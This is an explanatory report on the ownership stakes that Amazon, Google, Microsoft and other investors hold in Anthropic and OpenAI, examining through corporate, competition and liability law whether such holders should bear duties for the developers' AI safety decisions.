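# Governance duties for investors and cloud providers with large stakes in AI developers

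## Who holds the stakes, and on what terms

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training takes a great deal of computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic have raised many billions of dollars from the companies that sell it to them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are cloud providers, which rent out computing power from their data centres. Each also owns a minority stake (less than half of the shares or votes) in at least one developer whose models compete with its own. A strategic investor is a shareholder that supplies, buys from or competes with the company it has invested in.

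Suppose a cloud provider owns a seventh of an AI developer, rents it computers, and learns that the developer is about to take a dangerous risk, such as releasing a model that failed a safety test. The provider could be required to engage, which means trying to change the developer's conduct through meetings, letters, votes or shareholder proposals. It might have to disclose its ties to the developer, check the developer's conduct before supplying more computing power, or pay for part of any resulting damage. Or it might owe nothing, on the view that safety is the job of the developer's own board. Which of these makes sense depends a good deal on what the provider has bought, and these stakes are often more unusual than "a seventh of the company" suggests.

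### The holdings at the end of 2026

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that it raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share. Two days earlier, Anthropic had amended its prospectus to show what its largest backers would own after the listing. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* gives the stakes as 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google. None of those shares carries a general vote. The percentages assume a price in the middle of a $70 to $78 range. Anthropic then sold more shares at a higher price, so the true figures are probably a few tenths of a percentage point lower.

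Seven technology companies also agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers alongside the public offering. Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic* names the buyers as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each.

The figures for OpenAI are less certain. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised itself as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Microsoft held 27% after the reorganisation, according to a report at the time, NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, still gives 27%, but Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000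 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* describes the stake as shrinking, so 27% is better read as an upper limit than as the current figure. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit from which the company grew, has 26%. In the summer of 2026 Amazon finished paying $50 billion for a stake of roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

Nvidia and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank also hold OpenAI shares. The percentages given for their stakes are estimates, like those Siegler (2026) assembled for the large technology companies in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*. Siegler warns that the numbers are imperfect because the developers have raised money so often and through so many instruments.

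| Developer | Holder | Share of the company | Other tie to the developer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.7% (23.8% if all its notes converted) | Supplies cloud services and chips, resells the models | Asianet Newsable |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.7% | Supplies cloud services and chips, competes in models | Asianet Newsable |
| Anthropic | Nvidia | $10 billion of shares in the placement | Makes AI chips | Clubic |
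| OpenAI | Microsoft | 27% in October 2025, shrinking since | Supplies cloud services, takes a share of revenue | NDTV Profit, Ámbito |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 26% | Non-profit parent | Ámbito |
| OpenAI | Amazon | Roughly 5% | Cloud provider, and part-owner of Anthropic | Insider Monkey |
| OpenAI | Nvidia, SoftBank | No firm figure | Chipmaker; partner in data centres | |

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each own stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which are rivals. A duty that let any of these investors examine one developer's safety work more closely would therefore expose that work to a part-owner of the developer's competitor.

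The stakes are also very large in dollars but small relative to their owners' market value. At the prices in the prospectus, Amazon's holding was worth $135 billion to $150 billion, which Asianet Newsable estimates is about 5% of Amazon's market value. For Google's parent, Alphabet, the figure is closer to 4%. Amazon still booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Fortune (2026).

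### Shares, notes and promises to buy

Amazon and Google's shares in Anthropic give them a claim on profits but, unlike ordinary shares, no vote. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic designed this stock, called Class N, for strategic investors, and that it becomes ordinary voting stock only when the owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. So Amazon cannot vote its 14.7% on general matters, but a pension fund that bought the same shares from Amazon could. Threatening to sell is about the only pressure the stock itself allows, but Amazon cannot sell its shares for the first six months to a year after the listing.

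Much of the money was invested through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may exchange for shares at a preset price. For Amazon and Google, that price was about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan. At $2.09, each $1,000 converts into about 478 shares, worth nearly $40,000 at the listing price. Until it converts, the lender is a creditor with no shareholder's vote, though it gains from a rise in the share price much as an owner would.

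Amazon has converted only some of its notes. Converting all of them would give it 23.8% of Anthropic, but it has a 12% ownership cap, which it has chosen not to waive. Google's cap is 14.99%. Neither Infobae nor Clubic explains how Amazon can hold 14.7% under a 12% cap. Amazon is also converting preferred stock, and the cap may count only shares converted from notes, but this is a guess. The caps complicate any duty that begins at a given percentage of shares, because a 20% threshold would miss Amazon even though its financial interest in Anthropic is closer to a quarter.

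Amazon put in $8 billion in 2023 and 2024, added $5 billion in 2026 and has promised up to $20 billion more. Google has invested $10 billion on top of its early rounds and committed up to $30 billion more, part of which it spent in the private placement. Infobae dates the $10 billion to 2024, but that cannot be right if Google had invested only about $3 billion in total by late October 2025, as NDTV Profit reported at the time.

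Developers in turn make compute commitments to their suppliers, which are contractual promises to buy a stated amount of computing power over several years. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over a decade. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that pace the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue, though the ratio overstates the burden because Anthropic's sales are growing quickly. Still, a long pause in selling its models would be very costly for a developer with bills of that size, and its suppliers would have reason to worry too.

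A cloud provider also has leverage that owning shares doesn't give it, because a developer can't train models without computing power. The wording of each contract determines whether the provider may withhold it over a safety concern without breaching the contract.

### What the FTC found in the partnership contracts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, has seen more of that wording than any other outsider who has written about it at length. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to answer questions and submit documents, using a power to study business practices without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the resulting report by the agency's technology staff, covers three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon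 with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic.

The FTC staff report has limits as evidence. The companies supplied information only through September 2024, the FTC blacked out key passages, and the staff often attribute a right to "at least one partnership" without saying which one.

The staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud provider's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one entitled the provider to advance notice of important decisions. They saw these rights as a potential way to influence a developer, and added that providers differed in how much they had used them. A provider with both rights could object to a release in advance, but those rights alone would not let it block the release.

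Microsoft also used to have a board observer at OpenAI, meaning a representative who attends directors' meetings without voting. It gave up the seat in July 2024 while competition authorities were looking at the partnership. A company spokesperson said that Microsoft would go on receiving information from OpenAI, and that regular stakeholder meetings would cover, among other things, collaboration on safety and security. (One person had also sat on both companies' boards at once for more than three years.)

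The findings on information matter more for a duty to check a developer's conduct. FTC staff describe providers with access to model specifications, development methods, and the processes developers use to test and deploy their models. One provider looked at weekly revenue trends. At least one partnership let the companies exchange employees, who could work inside the partner's teams, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Some providers may therefore already see information that an ordinary shareholder never would. But they did not ask for this access in order to police safety, and at least one wanted the partnership to fill a gap until its own models could compete.

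A model licence gives its holder the right to use a developer's models, and sometimes the methods and code behind them. Several of the partnerships included such rights. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". An investor that pressed a developer to stop could therefore carry on the work itself if its licence were broad enough.

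Exclusivity clauses tie a developer to a single supplier or seller, and parity clauses entitle a partner to terms as good as anyone else's. Under at least one parity arrangement, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud. The clause has a commercial purpose, but it also involves the partner in every launch.

Revenue shares pay the provider a portion of the developer's sales. Along with the compute commitments, they let a provider earn money from a developer whatever happens to the share price. FTC staff use the term "circular spending" for one part of this arrangement, in which the provider invests cash and the developer hands much of it back as payment for cloud services. According to public accounts, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google. One provider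 noted that it took little risk in building data centres for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it in-house if the partner ran out of money.

Much of this has changed since September 2024. Public reports then put Anthropic's commitment to Amazon at $4 billion or more, and the present figure is 25 times that. FTC staff also cited a reported cap of $92 billion on the profit that OpenAI would allocate to Microsoft, but OpenAI abolished its profit cap in its October 2025 reorganisation.

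Microsoft's exclusivity with OpenAI has weakened in stages. Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud provider in 2019, but OpenAI's needs outgrew what Microsoft could supply, and OpenAI made agreements with other companies, including Oracle and SoftBank for the Stargate data-centre project. *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that the October 2025 agreement still kept OpenAI's programming interface, through which other businesses build on its models, exclusive to Microsoft's Azure cloud until artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across the board) arrives. Microsoft has since made further concessions, and an Insider Monkey headline describes it as giving Amazon access while keeping control.

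The financial ties between AI developers and their cloud partners have not weakened. Microsoft took in $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, nearly 11% of its total revenue, according to Ámbito. OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed that figure. Anthropic also relies on its cloud partners for sales. About 44% of its revenue in the first three quarters of 2026 came from customers who bought access to its models through a cloud provider, which keeps a commission.

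It is unclear whether Amazon or Google still has the consultation and notice rights. Those rights come from contracts, so they could remain even though Class N stock has no vote.

### Who elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Financial Express and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* both describe them, drawing on the prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Claim on profits |
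|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share; 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through one company | 50.1% of general votes, in a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

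Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic intends it to have five trustees, with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The Trust chooses most of the board but cannot dismiss the chief executive or run the business. If the trustees disagreed with a safety decision, they could only replace directors and leave any further action to the board.

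Shareholders elect the other directors, and the founders control that vote through the Class F share. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the share's voting weight adjusts so that it always carries 50.1% of the votes on a general matter, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, and a majority is normally enough. If they cannot agree, the share generally follows the split among Class A holders. The founders also personally own about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, counting certain options, so together they hold more than 50.1% of the votes.

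This arrangement could end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. A further period of 450 days would then begin, after which Anthropic would take back the Class F share without payment. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose, but they couldn't do so quickly because the board would at that point divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. This is one reader's judgement, but it bears on how much safety oversight to assume the Trust already provides.

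Amazon and Google's 28.4% of Anthropic gives them no say in electing directors. An outside fund with Class A shares has little more power, because the founders' share would outvote all Class A holders combined by 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic built this structure to resist investors who might push for profit over its mission, but it is equally effective against investors who push for more caution.

OpenAI achieves a similar result with a simpler structure. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation own nearly equal shares, but only the Foundation appoints the board, as Pritchard points out. The Foundation controlled the commercial company after the reorganisation, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

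### Holders with different interests

Strategic investors earn money from a developer as owners, suppliers and resellers, and often compete with it as well. They have the most information and practical power, but also the most conflicting motives. A cloud provider may want its partner to be careful, since a disaster would hurt them both, but it also wants to sell that partner more computing power.

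Venture and sovereign funds come next in size. Venture funds buy stakes in private companies to sell later at a profit, and sovereign funds invest a state's money. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* lists, among others, the investment firm ICONIQ Capital with a stake worth about $17 billion, Menlo Ventures with more than $14 billion, and Singapore's GIC, which has invested about $4.5 billion. These figures come from earlier press reports because the prospectus does not name holders who own less than 5% and are not selling shares. A fund that plans to sell within a few years has less reason to care about harm that would occur in ten years, unless the prospect of that harm already lowers the price buyers will pay for the shares.

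Pension and index funds invest other people's savings and tend to hold for much longer. An index fund buys every company on a list, usually in proportion to its size, so its managers cannot sell a company's shares just because they think the company is reckless. The listing makes it easy for such funds to buy Anthropic's shares. Many were already exposed to Anthropic through their shares in its strategic investors. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is worth about 5% of Amazon's market value, so a saver with $1,000 in Amazon shares has around $50 indirectly invested in Anthropic.

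A universal owner is a fund so widely diversified that its own returns fall when one company harms the rest of the economy. If an AI developer made a billion dollars in a way that cost other companies ten billion, a universal owner would lose money overall, while a venture fund with a large stake in the developer might make a large profit.

### To whom a duty might run

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty on someone else's behalf, as directors do for a company and trustees do for pension savers. Much of the disagreement over what investors should do about AI safety is about who is owed that duty. The answer matters a great deal in the example of the developer with the failed safety test at the start of this section.

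A holder has duties to its own beneficiaries. Pension trustees answer to savers, and Amazon's directors answer to Amazon and its shareholders. The directors would ask how the release might affect Amazon, including its reputation, its cloud sales and a stake worth a twentieth of the company. If they expected the release to be profitable for Amazon, this duty would give them little reason to object, even if strangers bore most of the risk. Trustees of a universal owner could reason differently, because their savers also own shares in the companies that a bad release would damage. Using ownership rights responsibly when investing other people's money is usually called stewardship.

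The developer's directors primarily owe the duties to the company and its shareholders. A minority shareholder can ordinarily vote or sell in its own interest. Under Delaware law, however, a shareholder with enough power over a company to be a controlling stockholder owes fiduciary duties to the company and its other shareholders. These duties protect people who have invested in the developer, so someone who was harmed by its model but never bought a share would have no claim under them.

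A duty to the public would cover that person. Anthropic's directors already have something close to such a duty, because a public benefit corporation must weigh the interests of the people its conduct affects. But Amazon and Google don't take on that duty by holding shares. A public duty on shareholders would have to come from elsewhere, such as legislation or an international standard.

The most important standard here comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD asks businesses to carry out due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harm connected with their business, and expects them to use their leverage. Leverage here means the ability to change the conduct of whoever is causing the harm. Amazon has no general vote at Anthropic but has a supply contract worth more than $100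 billion, and whether that contract counts as leverage matters more than Amazon's 14.7% stake. Cloud providers could also owe a public duty as suppliers, whether or not they own shares. The nearest model is the know-your-customer check, in which a supplier verifies who a customer is and what the customer does with the service.

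## The case for leaving duties with the developer

Perhaps a cloud provider that owns part of an AI developer should have no duty for the developer's safety beyond obeying the law and keeping its contracts, which it must already do. The developer trains the model, runs the safety tests and chooses the release date, so on this view lawmakers who want more caution should require it of the developer. The case draws on company law, the way OpenAI and Anthropic have organised themselves, and competition law.

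### What shareholders owe by default

Limited liability means that a shareholder can lose what it put into a company but doesn't have to pay the company's debts. If one of Anthropic's models caused $1 trillion of damage and a court held Anthropic responsible for all of it, Anthropic would go bankrupt and Amazon's stake would become worthless. But the victims could not collect the rest from Amazon. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make an owner pay, usually when someone with complete control has used the company as a sham. A minority shareholder in a large listed company faces little risk of that.

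Limited liability lets people invest in businesses they don't run. Without it, a pension fund with shares in three thousand companies would need to watch all of them. It would also have to worry about how rich its fellow shareholders were, since creditors would go after whoever could pay. But when the damage exceeds what the company is worth, victims bear the rest of the loss, which is why some scholars want to extend liability to the shareholders of AI developers.

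Minority shareholders are also free to put their own interests first. *Influence Without Control* (Bishop, Grace and Nili, 2026) explains that directors owe duties of care and loyalty because they control the company. Shareholders generally don't control it, so they owe no such duties to the company or to each other. A fund with Class A shares in Anthropic could vote against an expensive safety programme because it preferred a dividend. It might have to justify that vote to its own savers, but Anthropic's other shareholders would have no legal grounds to complain.

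### Who counts as a controlling stockholder

The exception is the controlling stockholder. In 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla after finding that he controlled the company for the purposes of that deal with about 22% of its votes. (The state's Supreme Court later reversed the cancellation but left the findings of fact in place.) After the judge's ruling, Tesla moved to Texas, Musk urged other companies to leave Delaware, and in March 2025 the legislature responded by narrowing the definition of a controlling stockholder.

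Under the Delaware State Senate's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025), a shareholder must meet one of three tests, and the holdings of its affiliates and associates count as its own.

| Test | What the shareholder must have | Amazon at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes | Most of the votes for directors generally, or for the directors who hold a majority of the board's votes | No general vote |
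| Right to elect a board majority | A right, by contract or otherwise, to have its own choices elected to most of the board | No known right; the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most directors |
| One third of votes plus management | At least a third of the votes and authority over the running of the business, which together amount to the power of a majority holder | No general vote, so authority over the business can't be enough |

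Amazon falls well short of all of these tests. Even if it converted all its notes and every share could vote, it would hold less than a third of the votes. The statute also lets a court combine the votes of shareholders who act under an agreement, but Amazon's and Google's shares are non-voting, so combining them would give no votes. Amazon's supply contract doesn't help it meet the third test, because that test requires both the votes and the authority.

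The wording does appear to fit the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation, because of their power over the two companies' boards. The organisations that look like controlling stockholders are therefore those with formal power to protect each company's mission, rather than the cloud providers.

Even if Amazon did qualify as a controlling stockholder, under the same statute it wouldn't have to pay damages for carelessness. Whoever sued would have to show disloyalty, bad faith, deliberate wrongdoing or an improper personal benefit. A controller that read a worrying safety report too quickly and raised no objection would probably not owe damages.

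The legislature left shareholders able to sue anyone who knowingly helped directors breach their duties, even someone with no control over the company. A cloud provider might face such a claim if it knew that a developer's directors were acting in bad faith and helped them anyway. But the shareholder would first have to prove the directors' breach, and then that the provider knew about it.

The Delaware Supreme Court rejected a constitutional challenge to the new law in February 2026 and upheld its application to past events, according to WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

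### Basho and control by contract

Before 2025, Delaware judges also looked for "actual control", which could come from almost any source. Bishop and colleagues list seven cases before 2014 in which a court found that a minority shareholder had, or plausibly had, control, and sixteen from 2014 to 2024. The list is a selection they describe as representative, so the rise may partly reflect which cases they picked, but it helps explain why investors were nervous.

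The case closest to a cloud provider's position is *Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC v. Georgetown Basho Investors, LLC* (2018), which involved a database company that spent cash quickly and needed new investors every year or so. Vice Chancellor Laster found that Georgetown, an investment firm, had bought preferred stock that let it veto any new issue of equal or higher-ranking shares. When a venture fund offered Basho $10 million in 2012, Georgetown refused consent and proposed a loan of its own. It then held up an offer from a Japanese customer until Basho accepted the loan. Georgetown paid the loan out late and threatened to stop paying altogether.

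By early 2013 Basho had no other source of money and accepted Georgetown's terms, which gave Georgetown outright control. The company collapsed three years later. Laster held that Georgetown had already controlled Basho for the purposes of that financing, so it had to prove that the deal was entirely fair, in both its price and the way the parties reached it. Georgetown failed to do so. Laster ordered the firm and its head to pay about $17.5 million, and ordered them and one of the firm's employees to pay about $2.8 million more for what they did after the financing. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in *Davenport v. Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC* (2019).

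Laster wrote that "when cash is like oxygen, self-interested steps to choke off the air supply" are strong evidence of control. A frontier AI developer depends on computing power almost as heavily. Laster also wrote that being a key customer or supplier could be a source of control, citing an earlier case in which the investors were the company's only significant customers. Bainbridge, in *A Course Correction for Controlling Shareholder Transactions*, warned that this reasoning could lead a court to find that someone who owned no stock was a controller. He meant this as a criticism, though someone worried about cloud providers might think the result sensible.

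Laster said that holding the veto would not by itself have made Georgetown a controller. Georgetown had to use it, and it also spread misinformation, interfered with Basho's managers and made threats. Earlier judges had held that someone who exercises a contractual right, even in a way that leaves a company no choice, is using its own property and owes no duty to others. So Amazon would not have become a controller under the old test by signing a large supply contract with Anthropic.

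Using the contract to force a decision carries more legal risk. If Amazon threatened to withhold chips unless Anthropic delayed a model, Anthropic's directors might give in against their own judgement. Another shareholder could then argue that Amazon, which also sells AI models, had taken control of the decision and profited from the delay. Under *Basho*, Amazon might have to prove that the outcome was fair. The claim would be weak if Amazon gained nothing from the delay that other shareholders didn't share. Still, a safety duty that required Amazon to press hard would push it towards the kind of behaviour for which Georgetown was held liable.

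It isn't settled whether *Basho* survives the 2025 statute. The statute's definitions begin "For purposes of this section", and the section is mostly about how to approve deals in which a controller has a conflict of interest. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock conclude that the new definition only determines who can use those approval procedures, and that judges can still find control under the old test. But the statute also provides that "No person shall be deemed a controlling stockholder" without meeting one of the three tests. *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025), a post on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, calls the professors' claim "jaw-dropping".

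Practitioners seem to assume that the new definition applies across Delaware company law. All ten corporate lawyers interviewed by Bishop and colleagues did, although they came from the researchers' own network and the courts may disagree. In June 2026 Vice Chancellor Lori Will held that a neighbouring provision, on the independence of directors, applies beyond section 144 (Skadden, *New Day, New Rules*, 2026). *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets New Section 144 and Applies Heightened Presumption* (Simmerman, Sorrels and Cramer, 2026) reports that her case was about pay, so the ruling suggests how courts might read the new definition but doesn't settle it. A guide from the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) still lists the old test next to the new one.

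If the broad reading is right, *Basho* can't apply to a holder like Amazon, because no amount of contractual pressure makes up for having no votes. If the narrow reading is right, *Basho* is still a risk, but probably a modest one. In 2025 the Court of Chancery held that an investor with 41% of a company lacked control over a disputed transaction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Parses ‘Control’ as Musk, SB 21 Appeals Loom* (2025). Foley & Lardner's *Guilbeau v. Footprint Int’l Holdco, Inc* (2026) describes a case in which Laster himself dismissed claims against an alleged minority controller, even though the 2025 amendments did not apply.

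### The risk of stepping in

Two older cases show why lawyers tell owners to stay out of a company's dangerous operations. Unlike *Basho*, both involve harm to people outside the company.

*United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) arose from a polluted chemical plant in Michigan. The US government wanted the parent company to help pay for the clean-up, because the subsidiary that had run the plant could not. The US Supreme Court held that owning the subsidiary was not enough to make the parent liable. A parent becomes directly liable under the federal clean-up law if it runs the facility itself, which means managing or directing operations related to pollution. One of the parent's own employees had taken a prominent part in the plant's environmental affairs, so the Court sent the case back for further examination of his role.

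The Court also left room for ordinary supervision. A parent can monitor its subsidiary's performance, oversee its budget and set general policies without becoming liable for the pollution. By analogy, a shareholder that reads a developer's safety reports is fairly safe, while one whose staff help decide whether a model has passed its tests is more exposed. (The case interprets a single environmental statute, so the analogy is only a guide.)

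The UK Supreme Court went somewhat further in *Vedanta Resources v. Lungowe* (2019). About 1,800 Zambian villagers sued a mining company and its British parent, Vedanta, saying that the company's copper mine had poisoned their water. The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead in England, and it found the claim arguable. Whether Vedanta owed the villagers a duty depended on how far it had taken over, supervised or advised on the running of the mine. Vedanta had published material describing how it set environmental standards across its group, trained staff and checked compliance. The court added that a parent company that publicly claims to supervise a subsidiary might owe a duty even if it doesn't do so in practice.

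These incentives are a problem for anyone who wants investors to care about safety. An owner that ignores its mine has a better legal defence than one that sends in engineers who do their work badly. A cloud provider's lawyers could reasonably advise it to ask fewer questions about a developer's models, and certainly not to advertise that it monitors them.

But Vedanta and the parent in *Bestfoods* controlled their subsidiaries, and a shareholder with a 14.7% stake and no vote is much further from running the company. A statute that required a provider to carry out certain checks could also remove most of the problem by protecting it from liability for carrying them out in good faith.

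### Keeping investors away from safety decisions

OpenAI and Anthropic have taken steps to stop investors from deciding how much safety to trade for profit. Anthropic uses non-voting shares and an independent trust. State officials wrote part of OpenAI's arrangement for this.

OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities, so it needed Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta not to oppose its October 2025 reorganisation. They obtained several conditions. On questions of safety and security, the commercial company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The OpenAI Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove those directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can stop a model's release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the commercial company's board but can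 attend its meetings. OpenAI also had a year to ensure that at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, were not on the commercial board.

A legal duty on Microsoft to influence OpenAI's safety decisions would conflict with these terms. Microsoft gets a share of OpenAI's revenue, so it might lose money if the committee held back a model. Jennings and Bonta wanted to keep that kind of motive out of safety decisions, but a duty to engage would give Microsoft a reason, and perhaps a right, to take part in them.

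The objection doesn't rule out every investor duty, however. The terms bar OpenAI's directors from weighing shareholders' financial interests, but not from listening to a shareholder who has found a dangerous flaw. Microsoft could have a duty to report what it knows to the Safety and Security Committee without getting a say in the committee's response.

The people who protect the mission may also do it badly. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call them "self-appointed mission guardians", people who can overrule investors for the sake of a public purpose and who answer only to themselves. The usual worry is that guardians will give in to commercial pressure and do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that they can also do too much, hurting investors and setting back their own cause.

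The main example offered for this view is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to let a board of independent directors, who chose their own successors, protect the company's social mission. For about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold their Unilever investments. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and Israeli-controlled territories, even though the directors had wanted to end those sales.

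Fried and Reiter add that Unilever's chief executive resigned and that the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. But Unilever also made an unpopular and unsuccessful bid for a £50 billion consumer health business in the same period, which probably explains some of this, so the reversal in Israel is better evidence.

Their second example is OpenAI. They argue that the board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 nearly wiped out the investors and may have left OpenAI less safe, because most of the directors lost their seats and several safety-minded researchers later left. Few people would dispute the departures, but it is much harder to know whether OpenAI is less safe than it would have been if the board had done nothing.

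Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because a large enough majority of stockholders can end the Long-Term Benefit Trust and remove the directors it appointed. They call this power a kill switch and expect it to discourage the trustees from doing anything drastic, but they concede that it also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. They wrote before Anthropic's listing, when the details weren't public. Now that the founders hold most of the general votes, outside investors may have much less power to use the kill switch than Fried and Reiter assumed.

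Two failures are too few to support a general theory, and Fried and Reiter don't claim that such guardians always fail. They say they don't know whether society is better off with guardians at OpenAI. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes.) But their paper weakens the claim that mission structures make other safeguards unnecessary, because even a guardian who makes no mistakes can restrain only one company, and they expect unguarded competitors to quickly take the business it turns down.

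Fried and Reiter's kill switch doesn't justify giving Amazon or Microsoft safety duties. It protects investors from guardians who spend too much of the investors' money on the mission. An investor that holds it has more power to make a developer less cautious, and no particular reason to make the developer more cautious.

### When influence becomes a merger

Competition authorities have their own reasons for wanting large technology companies not to interfere in how AI developers are run. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal as a merger if it gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, meaning its commercial strategy and direction, even without a majority stake.

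The CMA generally presumes that an investor with more than 25% of the votes has material influence, and it may examine any holding of 15% or more. It can also find material influence below 15% based on other factors, such as board seats, special expertise or the company's dependence on the investor for money or supplies. The two levels above material influence are actual control of policy and a majority of the votes, and moving up a level can count as a new merger.

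The CMA examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI for more than a year. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained actual control, partly because OpenAI had come to rely on it less for computing power. There was therefore no new merger to review. The CMA had closed its Google-Anthropic case in November 2024, finding that Google's investment and cloud contract did not give it material influence over Anthropic.

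In September 2024 the CMA found that it could not investigate Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million and the two companies did not have a large enough combined share of any UK market. The turnover threshold has since risen to £100 million, but Anthropic has grown much faster. If it earned $16.8 billion every quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, it would pass the threshold with only about 0.2% of its annual sales coming from UK customers.

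So size would probably not exempt Amazon from a review if it gained new influence over Anthropic today. Suppose Parliament required large investors to improve the safety decisions of AI developers, and Anthropic gave Amazon a right of consultation on every major release so that it could comply. Because release dates are a matter of commercial strategy as well as safety, the agreement that satisfied Amazon's safety duty might also give it material influence over Anthropic.

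US law requires buyers to notify the authorities before large share purchases, but exempts some that are purely for investment. An investor with a legal duty to influence a developer's safety decisions could hardly claim that its purchase was purely for investment. Bishop and colleagues describe how the restaurant group Biglari Holdings paid $850,000 to settle a case after its chief executive sought two board seats at a company whose shares it had bought without notifying the authorities. The activist fund ValueAct paid $11 million in 2016, when its internal messages showed that it planned to influence two oil services companies.

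The overlap in ownership between OpenAI and Anthropic is a bigger worry. If a shareholder in both had to press them to delay risky models, it would be influencing the release plans of two direct rivals. Even if its reasons were excellent, this could look very much like helping competitors agree on when to launch.

These problems make a duty more expensive and harder to design, but not impossible. Biglari and ValueAct paid penalties for failing to file paperwork, not for influencing a company, which is legal. A finding of material influence allows the CMA to examine a deal, but to block the deal, the CMA must also show that it is likely to harm competition. Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI for years and kept its stake. Lawmakers could also choose a duty that requires very little influence, such as telling a regulator about a safety problem.

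### Replies from those who want wider duties

People can oppose duties for investors and still support regulating AI developers. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating developers as whole companies, an approach known as entity-based regulation. Most proposals at the time applied to individual models, usually once training had used a certain amount of computing power. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, regulators would oversee how companies that spend very large sums on AI research manage risk. This has the advantage of covering dangers that arise inside a company before it releases anything.

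California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025 places its duties on developers rather than on the companies that fund them. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

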